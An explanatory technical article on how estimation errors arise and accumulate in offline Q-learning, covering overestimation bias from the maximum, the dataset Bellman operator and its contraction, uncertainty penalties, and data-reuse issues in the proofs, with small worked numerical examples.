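# How errors accumulate in pessimistic offline Q-learning

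## Offline Q-learning and the problem of a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, usually called the agent, acts in an environment, observes the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. It usually learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the agent must learn to act well only from a fixed record of past decisions and their results. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives clinical trials, autonomous systems and online advertising as examples of fields where new data are expensive or risky to collect.

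Q-learning, one of the most popular reinforcement learning methods, was introduced by Watkins in 1989. It estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run, basing each estimate partly on other estimates. Experience tends to expose mistakes while the agent can still act, but with a fixed dataset they can persist and feed into one another. The theory of pessimistic offline Q-learning concerns how large the accumulated error can become and how much it helps to deliberately lower estimates that the data support poorly.

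### States, actions and values

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every state.

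A reward that arrives t steps from now has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent starts in state s and follows policy π. If each reward is at most 1, this value is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This bound is also the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

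The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the same discounted sum when the first action is a, regardless of what π would choose, and π chooses every action after that. Some policy π⋆ is at least as good as every other policy from every state, and V⋆ and Q⋆ denote its value function and Q-function. Anyone who knew Q⋆ could act optimally without further planning by taking the action with the highest Q⋆ in each state. For any Q-function, accurate or not, the policy that takes the highest-valued action in each state is called its greedy policy.

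One way to find Q⋆ is the Bellman update, named after Richard Bellman. It turns any Q-function Q into a new one, TQ:

(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

The expectation E is over the next state s′. The new value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. Q⋆ is the only function that the update leaves unchanged. Value iteration starts from an arbitrary function, such as zero everywhere, and applies the update repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ (the update is a contraction), so the sequence converges to Q⋆.

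### What a fixed dataset changes

Value iteration needs the true rewards and transition probabilities. In the offline problem there is only a list of transitions (s, a, r, s′) that some behaviour policy, or a mixture of several, has left behind. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, set out the basic recipe for this case, fitted Q-iteration. It begins with an estimate Q̂ equal to zero. For every transition in the list it computes a target,

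r + γ · max over a′ of Q̂(s′,a′),

and then runs an ordinary regression that predicts the targets from the pairs (s,a). The fitted function becomes the new Q̂, and the procedure repeats. The transitions stay the same from round to round; only the targets change. After the last round the greedy policy of Q̂ is the answer. The regression can be a set of decision trees, as in the 2005 paper, or a neural network. In a problem small enough for a table it amounts to averaging the targets for each state-action pair.

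Bootstrapping means using one estimate in the target for another. Bootstrapping allows the method to learn from single-step records, which it could not otherwise do, but also spreads errors from one estimate to another.

The errors begin as sampling noise. An average over n samples has a standard error proportional to 1/√n, so an action that appears 100 times in the data has a tenth of the standard error of an equally variable action that appears once. Behaviour policies tend to favour some actions heavily, so the counts are uneven. If the procedure only averaged, the noise would push some values up and others down with no overall bias, but the maximum in the target favours values that are too high and so biases the estimates upward.

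Suppose a state has m actions, all with the same true value v, and each estimate is v plus an independent error drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Each estimate is right on average. The probability that all m errors fall below some x in that range is ((x+ε)/2ε)^m, so the largest error averages ε(m−1)/(m+1). The maximum estimate is therefore too high by ε/3 on average with two actions, and by about 0.82ε with ten. Thrun and Schwartz derived this formula in 1993. After discounting, this average error makes each target too high by as much as γε(m−1)/(m+1).

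The bias does not depend on the errors being evenly distributed or independent, though assuming so simplifies the calculation. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that if the m true values are equal, and the errors sum to zero with mean square C > 0, then the maximum exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m−1)). With two actions, for example, the errors must be +√C and −√C, so the maximum is too high by √C. The bias can also arise without noisy data. In one demonstration, they fitted a polynomial to each of ten actions, using exact values at a limited set of states, with a different gap in the samples for each action. The maximum of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial, which passed through every sample, overestimated by more because it was less accurate in the gaps.

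An agent that can still interact with its environment can correct an overestimated value by trying the action and receiving less reward than it expected. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) attributes the difficulty of offline learning to the loss of this correction. The regression fits the Q-function only on actions that the behaviour policy took, but its targets use the values of actions that the learned policy prefers, which are those with high estimates. An action that the data barely cover can therefore keep an inflated value indefinitely, and repeated updates can spread the error to every state-action pair that leads to it.

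More data of the same kind does not always help. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions whose mean rewards are 1 and 0, with normally distributed noise of variance 1. All but one of the N samples come from the good action. Picking the action with the higher average reward in the data loses at least 0.075 in expectation, however large N becomes, because the bad action's average still rests on one noisy sample. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives a more extreme example with 1,000 actions. The first succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 samples. The other 999 succeed 1% of the time and have one sample each. At least one bad action will almost certainly have succeeded on its only try, so the good action almost never has the highest average.

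Double Q-learning, a well-known correction, keeps two estimates and uses one to select the action and the other to evaluate it, so that an error that gets an action selected does not also inflate its evaluation. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), the version for neural networks, Double DQN, only partly removes the bias. Double Q-learning is also limited when the dataset has few samples of an action, because each sample can inform only one of two separately trained estimates.

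### A one-state example

A problem with one state and two actions, a and b, is enough to show the arithmetic. Both actions lead back to the same state. The discount factor is 0.9, so the effective horizon is 10. The true mean reward is 0.6 for a and 0.5 for b.

Always playing a is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is the optimal value. Always playing b is worth 5. The optimal Q-values are Q⋆(a) = 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 and Q⋆(b) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.9. Q⋆(b) is the value of playing b once and a ever after, so it is only 0.1 below the optimum, while always playing b falls 1 below it.

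The dataset holds 100 samples of a, with an average reward of 0.6, and one sample of b, with a reward of 1. The estimate for a happens to be exact, and the estimate for b is 0.5 too high. Such a dataset is not unusual. If every reward is either 0 or 1, a single sample of b has a reward of 1 half the time. In this example, only the rewards are uncertain, and the transitions need no estimating. Chen and colleagues instead assume known rewards and unknown transitions in their general analysis, and remark that unknown rewards would add only moderate difficulty.

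### Three different errors

"Error" in offline Q-learning can mean any of three quantities. The first is the error in the Q-function, usually the largest gap between Q̂ and Q⋆ over all state-action pairs. The second is the error in a policy's predicted value, which is the value estimated from Q̂ minus the policy's true value. The third is suboptimality, the true value of the optimal policy minus that of the returned policy. Only suboptimality affects a user who deploys the policy, but most proofs bound it through the other two.

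The one-state problem shows how much they can differ. The estimates below are made up for illustration and do not come from the dataset above.

| Estimates Q̂(a), Q̂(b) | Greedy policy | Largest error in Q̂ | Predicted minus true value of the greedy policy | Suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.00, 7.90 | always a | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 6.00, 0.00 | always a | 5.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.94, 5.96 | always b | 0.06 | 0.96 | 1 |

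Overestimating every action's value by 2 does no harm, because the ranking of the actions stays the same. Greatly underestimating b's value does no harm either. But two errors of 0.06 in opposite directions reverse the ranking and reduce the value obtained by one unit.

This amplification is bounded. Let ε be the largest error in Q̂, and let π be its greedy policy. In any state, the action π chooses has an estimate at least as high as that of the optimal action. Each estimate is off by at most ε, so the chosen action's true Q⋆ is at most 2ε below the best. The policy can lose this much at every step, so the discounted sum of the losses is at most 2ε/(1−γ). For the last row of the table, this bound is 1.2 and the actual loss is 1. *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) proves the corresponding bound for estimates of V⋆, with 2γ/(1−γ) in place of 2/(1−γ).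 The extra γ appears because the policy chooses actions using the estimated value of the next state, which is discounted by one step.

Researchers who discuss overestimation often plot the second quantity, the gap between estimated and actual performance. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured it on Atari video games for DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network. They compared the network's value estimates with the discounted reward the finished policy collected, and the estimates consistently ended up much too high. In the two games with the most extreme overestimates, scores fell at about the time the overestimation began. DQN was learning online in these tests, so interaction evidently doesn't fully prevent overestimation. Kumar and colleagues rely on the distinction between the first and second quantities in designing their method, conservative Q-learning. Its main form requires only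 that the Q-function, averaged over the policy's own actions, not exceed the policy's true value, so individual entries may still be too high.

How the second quantity governs the third is the subject of a short theorem by Buckman and colleagues. Take a method that predicts a value V̂(π) for each policy and returns the policy π̂ with the highest prediction. Writing V(π) for the true value, the suboptimality splits into three differences:

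V(π⋆) − V(π̂) = [V(π⋆) − V̂(π⋆)] + [V̂(π⋆) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, since π̂ has the highest prediction. The gap in return between π⋆ and π̂ is therefore at most the underestimation of π⋆ plus the overestimation of π̂. (The full theorem is slightly more general and allows any good policy in place of π⋆.) The first term is small if the dataset is informative about one good policy. The second is sure to be small only if no policy has a badly inflated prediction, because the method will return whichever one does. With many states, there are too many policies for any realistic dataset to cover. Deliberately low estimates reduce the second term but enlarge the first. The case for pessimism is that this tradeoff is usually worthwhile, although the theorem does not determine how low the estimates should be.

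### Origins

The ideas behind offline Q-learning predate the field's current name. Ernst and his co-authors named fitted Q-iteration in 2005, building on earlier work that combined value iteration with regression. Existing bounds on approximate value iteration assumed a limit on the worst error over all states, which regression methods do not normally provide. In *Error Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration* (2005) and a longer 2007 paper, Munos replaced the worst error with an average one, which added a factor for the mismatch between the training data and the states that policies later visit. Chen and colleagues date the revival of the subject, under the label "offline", to around 2020. The conservative Q-learning paper and the theorem on over- and underestimation both appeared that year, and pessimism soon became the default. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement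 Learning* (2026) calls conservatism the field's dominant design principle and traces it to the assumption that the learned policy is deployed immediately, with no further learning.

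## The Bellman operator built from a dataset

When fitted Q-iteration uses a table, its averaging step is a Bellman update for the environment that the dataset describes, which differs slightly from the real one. The method therefore converges reliably, but to the solution of the dataset's environment.

### From counts to an operator

Let n(s,a) be the number of transitions in the dataset that start from the pair (s,a). Let r̂(s,a) be their average reward, and let P̂(s′|s,a) be the fraction of them that end in state s′. The average of the targets is then

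(T̂Q)(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + γ · Σ over s′ of P̂(s′|s,a) · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

The map T̂, called the dataset Bellman operator, has the same form as the true update T but uses estimated rewards and transition probabilities. Tabular fitted Q-iteration is thus ordinary value iteration in an estimated environment, where observed frequencies serve as exact probabilities. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a plug-in approach, which estimates the model and then plans as if it were correct. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) proves that Q-learning on transitions sampled from a fixed batch converges to the optimal values of the same estimated environment, even though it never builds the model explicitly. Buckman and colleagues call such methods naïve because they treat estimates from the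 data as exact, and they include DQN with a fixed store of transitions in this group.

The formula is undefined for a pair that never occurs in the data, so each method needs a convention. Chen and colleagues assume such a pair moves to each of the S states with probability 1/S. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) sends it to an artificial final state with a reward equal to the pair's initial value estimate, so that estimate never changes. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026), which uses pessimistic value iteration as a baseline, fixes unseen pairs at the lowest value the reward scale allows.

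Without a penalty, this choice can decide the policy. Under the 1/S rule, an untried action is worth its reward plus the discounted average value of all states, so it looks attractive wherever the recorded actions lead to worse-than-average states. If the pair instead keeps a high initial value, the greedy policy will choose it. The 1/S rule is harmless for Chen and colleagues only because they subtract a penalty of more than 1/(1−γ) from every unseen pair. Before the penalty, an update is at most 1 + γ/(1−γ) = 1/(1−γ), so subtracting the penalty makes it negative, and their method then raises it to zero.

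### Why the iteration converges

The maximum norm ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ is the largest absolute difference between two Q-functions over all state-action pairs. The dataset operator T̂ contracts in this norm with factor γ, meaning that ‖T̂Q₁ − T̂Q₂‖ ≤ γ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ for any Q₁ and Q₂.

The proof needs one fact about maxima. Write V₁(s′) and V₂(s′) for the highest values of Q₁ and Q₂ in state s′, and let a₁ be the action that attains V₁(s′). Since V₂(s′) is at least Q₂(s′,a₁),

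V₁(s′) − V₂(s′) ≤ Q₁(s′,a₁) − Q₂(s′,a₁) ≤ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖.

Exchanging the two functions gives the same limit on V₂(s′) − V₁(s′). Taking a maximum therefore never increases the distance between two Q-functions (it is non-expansive). Now compare the two updates at any pair (s,a). The estimated rewards are the same in both and cancel, which leaves

|(T̂Q₁)(s,a) − (T̂Q₂)(s,a)| = γ · |Σ P̂(s′|s,a) · (V₁(s′) − V₂(s′))|.

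The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and probabilities are not negative, so the right side is at most

γ · Σ P̂(s′|s,a) · |V₁(s′) − V₂(s′)|.

By the fact about maxima, this is at most

γ · Σ P̂(s′|s,a) · ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ = γ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖,

where the last step holds because the estimated probabilities sum to one. The pair (s,a) was arbitrary, so the bound holds for the largest difference too.

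This argument does not depend on the accuracy of P̂, so the operator contracts just as well when a pair has one sample as when it has a million. The argument requires a tabular Q-function, because a regression that cannot reproduce the averages exactly may break the contraction.

Convergence follows. Each round multiplies the distance between successive estimates by at most γ, so those distances have a finite sum and the estimates approach a limit, Q̂⋆, that T̂ leaves unchanged. There cannot be two such limits, since one application of T̂ would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place. Starting from zero, the estimate Q̂ₖ after k rounds satisfies

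‖Q̂ₖ − Q̂⋆‖ ≤ γᵏ/(1−γ).

This bound falls below 0.01 after 66 rounds when γ = 0.9 and after 917 rounds when γ = 0.99. The number of rounds doesn't depend on the number of states or actions.

### How far the limit lies from the truth

Q̂⋆ solves the estimated environment and Q⋆ the true one. To compare them, let ε now stand for the largest error that a single dataset update makes when applied to the true optimum, ε = ‖T̂Q⋆ − TQ⋆‖. Each function is a fixed point of its own operator, so

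‖Q̂⋆ − Q⋆‖ = ‖T̂Q̂⋆ − TQ⋆‖ ≤ ‖T̂Q̂⋆ − T̂Q⋆‖ + ‖T̂Q⋆ − TQ⋆‖ ≤ γ‖Q̂⋆ − Q⋆‖ + ε.

Moving the first term on the right to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives

‖Q̂⋆ − Q⋆‖ ≤ ε/(1−γ).

A one-step error can grow by a factor of the effective horizon, and no more. Together with the convergence rate, the total error after k rounds is

‖Q̂ₖ − Q⋆‖ ≤ γᵏ/(1−γ) + ε/(1−γ).

More computation removes only the first term, and more or better data reduce only the second. Further iteration helps little once the first term is well below the second. Chen and colleagues stop when the first term reaches 1/N, where N is the number of transitions in the dataset.

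The size of ε follows from standard statistics, because Q⋆ does not depend on the data. For a given pair, T̂Q⋆ is an average of n independent targets r + γV⋆(s′), each between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average from the range of its terms, gives with probability at least 1−δ, for all pairs at once,

ε ≤ (1/(1−γ)) · √(log(2SA/δ)/(2n)),

where A is the number of actions and n is the smallest count of any pair. This is a demanding requirement. Take 100 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. A thousand samples of every pair then guarantee only that Q̂⋆ is within about 7.3 of Q⋆, on a scale that runs from 0 to 10. A single neglected pair is enough to ruin the guarantee.

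The bound also gives a loose guarantee for the policy. The greedy policy of an estimate with error e can lose up to 2e/(1−γ), so combining the two results allows a loss of 2ε/(1−γ)². Chen and colleagues instead compare the values of whole policies and account for how much the next state's value varies. When every pair has the same number of samples, their analysis requires about 1/(1−γ)³ samples per pair, divided by the square of the tolerated loss, ignoring logarithmic factors. Combining the two results would require 1/(1−γ)⁶ divided by the same quantity, which is a thousand times as many samples at γ = 0.9.

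*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* defines extrapolation error, a version of the gap for a single policy, as the difference between the policy's Q-function in the true environment and its Q-function in the environment built from the batch. At any state-action pair, this error is the one-step error there plus γ times the average error at the pairs that follow. If a policy in a deterministic environment uses only recorded transitions, the one-step errors along its path are all zero, and so is its extrapolation error.

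### The one-state example without a penalty

In the one-state problem the only error in the data is the average reward for b, which is 1 instead of 0.5. The dataset update is

Q̂ₖ(a) = 0.6 + 0.9·V̂ₖ₋₁ and Q̂ₖ(b) = 1 + 0.9·V̂ₖ₋₁,

where V̂ₖ₋₁ is the higher of the two previous values. Action b has the higher estimate in every round, so V̂ₖ = 1 + 0.9·V̂ₖ₋₁. Starting from zero this gives 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, or 10·(1 − 0.9ᵏ) in general.

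| Round k | Q̂ₖ(a) | Q̂ₖ(b), also the state value | Distance from the limit, 10 | Distance from the true optimum, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 8.10 | 4.10 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.71 | 7.29 | 3.29 |
| 9 | 5.73 | 6.13 | 3.87 | 0.13 |
| 22 | 8.62 | 9.02 | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| 66 | 9.59 | 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.99 |
| limit | 9.60 | 10.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

The estimated state value comes close to the optimal value around the ninth round and then moves away from it. Stopping there would give a good estimate by accident, but it would not improve the policy. Q̂ₖ(b) exceeds Q̂ₖ(a) by 0.4 in every round, so the greedy policy always plays b and has value 5, which is 1 below the optimal value.

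One dataset update of Q⋆ gives the correct value of 6 for a, but it gives 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 for b, where the true value is 5.9. So ε = 0.5, and the fixed-point bound is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The actual errors are 10 − 5.9 = 4.1 for b and 9.6 − 6 = 3.6 for a. The data on a are perfect, so all of its error comes from b through bootstrapping, because the estimate for a is computed as if b is taken next.

An equally large underestimate would have done almost no harm. If the single sample of b had a reward of 0, its estimated mean would have been 0.5 too low. The maximum would then have ignored b, the state value would have converged to 6, and the only error would have been 0.5 on b itself. The bound is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the sign of the error. More rounds would not correct the overestimate, but one more sample of b with a reward of 0 would lower its average to 0.5 and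 restore the right policy.

### Penalties that preserve the contraction

A pessimistic method subtracts an uncertainty penalty b(s,a) from each update. If the penalty is fixed in advance or depends only on the counts, the operator T̂ is still a contraction, because the penalty is the same in T̂Q₁ and T̂Q₂ and cancels along with the rewards when we take their difference. The method is then value iteration in an estimated environment with lower rewards. The operator also remains a contraction if negative results are raised to zero, since taking max(x, 0) never moves two numbers further apart.

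The baseline in *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* is of this kind, with a penalty equal to a constant c times √(log(SA/δ)/n(s,a)). The iteration converges for every c, but not always to a useful result. The experimenters varied c from 0 to 2. On deterministic grid mazes, the baseline recovered the optimal policy at every setting. On FrozenLake, a small grid where moves slip at random, a large c suppressed the few recorded arrivals at the goal and produced a policy worse than random. The experimenters settled on c = 0.1.

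A penalty that depends on the current values needs a proof. The reason to want one is that sampling error in P̂ matters only to the extent that the possible next states differ in value. Bernstein's inequality uses this: it bounds the error of an average mainly by its variance, where Hoeffding's uses the full range. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built such a penalty into value iteration, and Chen and colleagues give the same construction. With known rewards, n for n(s,a), and L for a constant times log(N/((1−γ)δ)), the penalty is

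b(s,a;V) = min{ max{ √(L·Var(V)/n), 2L/((1−γ)n) }, 1/(1−γ) } + 5/N,

where Var(V) is the variance of the next state's value under P̂. The penalised operator computes r + γ·ΣP̂V − b(s,a;V) and raises negative results to zero.

The worry is that a higher value in some next state could increase the variance, and with it the penalty, by more than it increases the average. The proof for γ ≥ 1/2 rules this out. Where the second or third expression sets the penalty, V has no effect on it. Where the variance term does, its rate of change with V(s′) is

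√(L/n) · P̂(s′|s,a) · (V(s′) − ΣP̂V) / √Var(V).

The variance term applies only when it exceeds 2L/((1−γ)n), which means that √(L/n)/√Var(V) is below (1−γ)/2. The difference V(s′) − ΣP̂V is at most 1/(1−γ). As V(s′) increases, the penalty therefore rises at a rate of at most P̂(s′|s,a)/2, while the discounted average rises at γP̂(s′|s,a), which is at least as fast. The penalty is also continuous where it switches from one expression to another, so raising V never lowers the result, and the operator is monotone.

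Adding a constant c ≥ 0 to every value also leaves the variance, and so the penalty, unchanged. The output therefore rises by γc before negative results are set to zero, and by at most γc afterwards. Set c = ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖, so that Q₁ ≤ Q₂ + c everywhere. On the straight path from Q₁ to Q₂ + c, the state values never spread wider than 1/(1−γ), so the limit on the slope applies throughout. By monotonicity, the update of Q₁ is then at most the update of Q₂ + c, which is at most the update of Q₂ plus γc. Exchanging Q₁ and Q₂ gives the same bound in the other direction, so the penalised operator contracts with factor γ.

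The convergence lemma below shows that, starting from zero, the estimates come within γᵏ/(1−γ) of the penalised fixed point after k rounds, as before. They also stay below it in every round, because zero lies below the fixed point and a monotone operator preserves the order. Stopping early can therefore only make the estimates more pessimistic. The lemma does not cover the quality of the resulting policy, which depends on the size of the penalty.

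Some plausible penalties can stop the operator from being monotone or a contraction. In *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025) wanted a penalty that does not grow with the horizon, and considered replacing 1/(1−γ) in the second expression with the span of V, its highest value minus its lowest. That term is then α/n times the span, where α is logarithmic in the size of the problem. Suppose this term sets the penalty, α/n is 0.1, and the state with the highest value makes up 5% of the sampled next states. Raising that state's value by 1 adds 0.05 to the average and 0.1 to the penalty, so the estimate falls even though a value has risen. To see how contraction can fail, suppose instead that this state's value falls by 1 and all the others rise by 1, but it remains the highest. The average rises by 0.95 − 0.05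 = 0.9 and the penalty falls by 0.2, a total change of 1.1, although no value has changed by more than 1. Their operator discounts both parts, so the factor is 1.1γ, which exceeds 1 once γ is above about 0.91.

Quantile clipping repairs the operator by cutting the highest values down to a quantile before computing the average and the penalty. A state with less than α/n of the estimated probability can then no longer determine the span. Clipping lowers the average by at most α/n times the span, and the operator is again monotone and contracts with factor γ.

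An update can also be pessimistic without subtracting a penalty. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) evaluates a policy by drawing several transition models from a distribution of plausible ones and using the k-th lowest of the values they predict, averaged over draws. This update is also a contraction, because if no predicted value changes by more than some amount, the k-th lowest doesn't either, as with the maximum.

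### When every round uses the same data

Contraction guarantees a limit, but the limit is pessimistic only if the penalty also exceeds the sampling error, |Σ(P̂ − P)V|, at the value function V that the method uses. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities bound this error when V is fixed independently of the data. V⋆ met this condition in the bound on ε, but the estimates V̂ₖ do not, because they are computed from the same P̂ that appears in the error. From the second round on, if some path leads from a next state back to the state-action pair being updated, the value of that next state can depend on the same samples the method is averaging.

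A sample average can be far from the true average when the function being averaged depends on the same sample. Suppose a state-action pair leads to each of 1,000 states with equal probability, and the data contain 100 transitions from that pair. For any function fixed in advance with values 0 and 1, the sample average has a standard error of at most 0.05. But a function chosen after seeing the data could equal 1 on the states that occurred in the sample and 0 elsewhere. Its sample average would be 1, while its true average would be at most 0.1. Value iteration does not choose its functions to produce this error, but a proof has to rule the error out.

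The simplest remedy is sample splitting, which gives each round its own portion of the data. The current estimate then comes from earlier portions and is independent of the new one, so the standard inequalities apply, but each average uses only a fraction of the samples. Splitting the 101 transitions of the one-state example over 66 rounds would leave one or two per round, and the single sample of b could be used in only one round. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier analysis by Rashidinejad and co-authors, with fresh samples in each round and a Hoeffding-style penalty, requires a number of samples that grows as 1/(1−γ)⁵. Their own method reuses all the data and requires 1/(1−γ)³. At γ = 0.99 these rates differ by a factor of 10,000, though part of the difference comes from their sharper penalty. For tasks with a fixed number of steps H, *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape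 Online RL* (2025) splits the recorded trajectories into H groups, one per step, and computes the values used at each step from other groups. The paper calls the technique suboptimal in its use of samples.

A covering argument uses all the data in every round. It lays a finite grid over the possible value functions before looking at the data and applies the inequality to every grid point at once. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) does this by replacing the estimated value function with a grid function that is within a small distance η of it at every state. The replacement changes the error by at most 2η, and the remaining error involves only functions fixed in advance. The error bound depends on the logarithm of the number of grid points. A table with S states needs about (1/((1−γ)η))^S grid points, so the logarithm is proportional to S and the bound grows by a factor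 of about √S.

Leave-one-out arguments avoid most of that loss. For a state s, Chen and colleagues construct an auxiliary environment that ignores the samples from s. It copies the estimated environment except in s, where the agent stays forever and collects a reward u at each step. Without a penalty, staying in s is worth u/(1−γ). If u equals (1−γ) times the original estimate V̂(s), state s keeps its value, and so do all the others, since nothing else has changed. With the penalty, u must also include the smallest penalty among the actions in s. The auxiliary solution thus reproduces the original value function but depends on the samples from s only through u.

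A grid over the single number u with spacing 1/N has at most 2N/(1−γ) points. For a million samples and γ = 0.99, the logarithm of the number of points is about 19, compared with more than 18,000 for a grid over all value functions of 1,000 states at the same resolution. Moving u to the nearest grid point changes one update by at most 1/N, so by the fixed-point argument used above for Q̂⋆ and Q⋆, the solution moves by at most 1/((1−γ)N). At the grid point, the value function is independent of the samples from s (given the counts), so Bernstein's inequality applies. The final bound has the same form as for a function fixed in advance, with slightly larger constants and logarithms. Zurek and colleagues use the same technique, with extra covering steps to handle quantile clipping.

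The resulting guarantee holds for value functions within 1/N of the penalised fixed point and does not cover the earlier rounds. This is sufficient because the contraction brings the last estimate within that distance, and the policy depends only on the last estimate.

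## How one-step errors add up over iterations

The bound ε/(1−γ) on the distance between Q̂⋆ and Q⋆ assumed that the Q-values are stored in a table, so that every round applies the same operator T̂ and T̂ is a contraction. Fitted Q-iteration with trees or a neural network guarantees neither property. A more general argument requires only that the true update T is a contraction, and adds up each round's distance from the exact update.

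### The error of a single round

The per-iteration error of round k is the difference between the Q-function that the round produces and the exact update of the one it started from:

eₖ = Q̂ₖ₊₁ − TQ̂ₖ

Every method that produces a sequence of Q-functions therefore satisfies Q̂ₖ₊₁ = TQ̂ₖ + eₖ, whether or not its own update contracts.

Several things contribute to eₖ. Suppose the method fits a function from some class, such as all networks of a given size, and then subtracts a penalty bₖ. Let f⋆ be the function in the class nearest to TQ̂ₖ, f̂ the one that best fits the round's targets, and f the one at which training stops. Then

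eₖ = (f⋆ − TQ̂ₖ) + (f̂ − f⋆) + (f − f̂) − bₖ.

The terms in brackets are, in order, the approximation error of the function class, the sampling error from a finite dataset and the optimisation error from incomplete training. The penalty, unlike these errors, is deliberate.

Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir (2026), in *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data*, bound the size of the three unintended parts when each round has a fresh batch of n transitions. Given the pair (s,a), the targets average to exactly (TQ̂ₖ)(s,a). The expected squared loss of any function f therefore exceeds that of TQ̂ₖ by the mean squared distance between the two. Suppose the loss measured on the batch is within Δ of the expected loss for every function in the class, and training stops within ε_opt² of the lowest measured loss. Using the first condition once for the fitted function and once for f⋆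 gives a mean squared error of at most ε_app² + 2Δ + ε_opt², where ε_app is the distance from f⋆ to TQ̂ₖ. The root-mean-square size of eₖ is then at most

ε_app + √(2Δ) + ε_opt.

Because of the square root, the sampling term shrinks slowly, as n^(−1/4) in the paper's general result, where n is the number of transitions per round. For linear classes, the term is 2B′·(2·log(6K/δ)/n)^(1/4) with probability 1−δ, where K is the number of rounds and B′ is about 20 if γ = 0.9 and rewards are at most 1. With a million transitions in each of 66 rounds and δ = 0.05, the term is still about 2.6, where values can be as large as 10. A sharper analysis in the same paper improves the rate to roughly 1/√n for classes that are not too large.

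A fixed dataset has no fresh batch for each round, so the averaging property fails from the second round on, as it did in the tabular case. Haußmann and colleagues handle a single reused dataset of independent transitions with a separate argument that holds for all pairs of regression function and target at once.

Reusing data also changes how errors combine across rounds. With fresh data, a positive sampling error in one round is as likely as not to be followed by a negative one. With reused data, the same lucky reward enters the average every round, so sampling error is largely systematic. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) also assume reused data in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*.

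Approximation error is also systematic if the targets keep a similar shape across iterations, because the function class then fails to represent them in the same places. A penalty always has the same sign. If it equals b at every state-action pair and no value is clipped at a lower bound, it lowers every Q-value by b/(1−γ) in the limit and does not change the greedy policy.

Optimisation error can slow convergence without changing the limit. Suppose each round of training moves the estimate only a fraction η of the way from Q̂ₖ to the exact update TQ̂ₖ. The error is then eₖ = −(1−η)(TQ̂ₖ − Q̂ₖ), which goes to zero as the estimates converge. This is not guaranteed if the network's training stops at an arbitrary point.

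### Unrolling the recursion

Since Q⋆ = TQ⋆ and T contracts,

‖Q̂ₖ₊₁ − Q⋆‖ = ‖TQ̂ₖ − TQ⋆ + eₖ‖ ≤ γ‖Q̂ₖ − Q⋆‖ + ‖eₖ‖.

Write D for the initial error ‖Q̂₀ − Q⋆‖. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

- after one round, γD + ‖e₀‖;
- after two rounds, γ²D + γ‖e₀‖ + ‖e₁‖;
- after three rounds, γ³D + γ²‖e₀‖ + γ‖e₁‖ + ‖e₂‖.

After K rounds,

‖Q̂_K − Q⋆‖ ≤ γ^K·D + Σ from k=0 to K−1 of γ^(K−1−k)·‖eₖ‖.

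An error made in round k passes through the K−1−k updates that follow it, and each of them discounts it once more. The last error passes through none and counts in full. At γ = 0.9, an error made 22 rounds before the last one has a weight of about 0.1. At γ = 0.99 it takes about 230 rounds to fade that far. If no error is larger than ε, the weights form a geometric series and the sum is at most

ε·(1 + γ + … + γ^(K−1)) = ε·(1−γ^K)/(1−γ) ≤ ε/(1−γ).

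This bound has the same form as the tabular one, but ε is now a limit on the errors at the estimates the method visits, rather than the error of one update at Q⋆.

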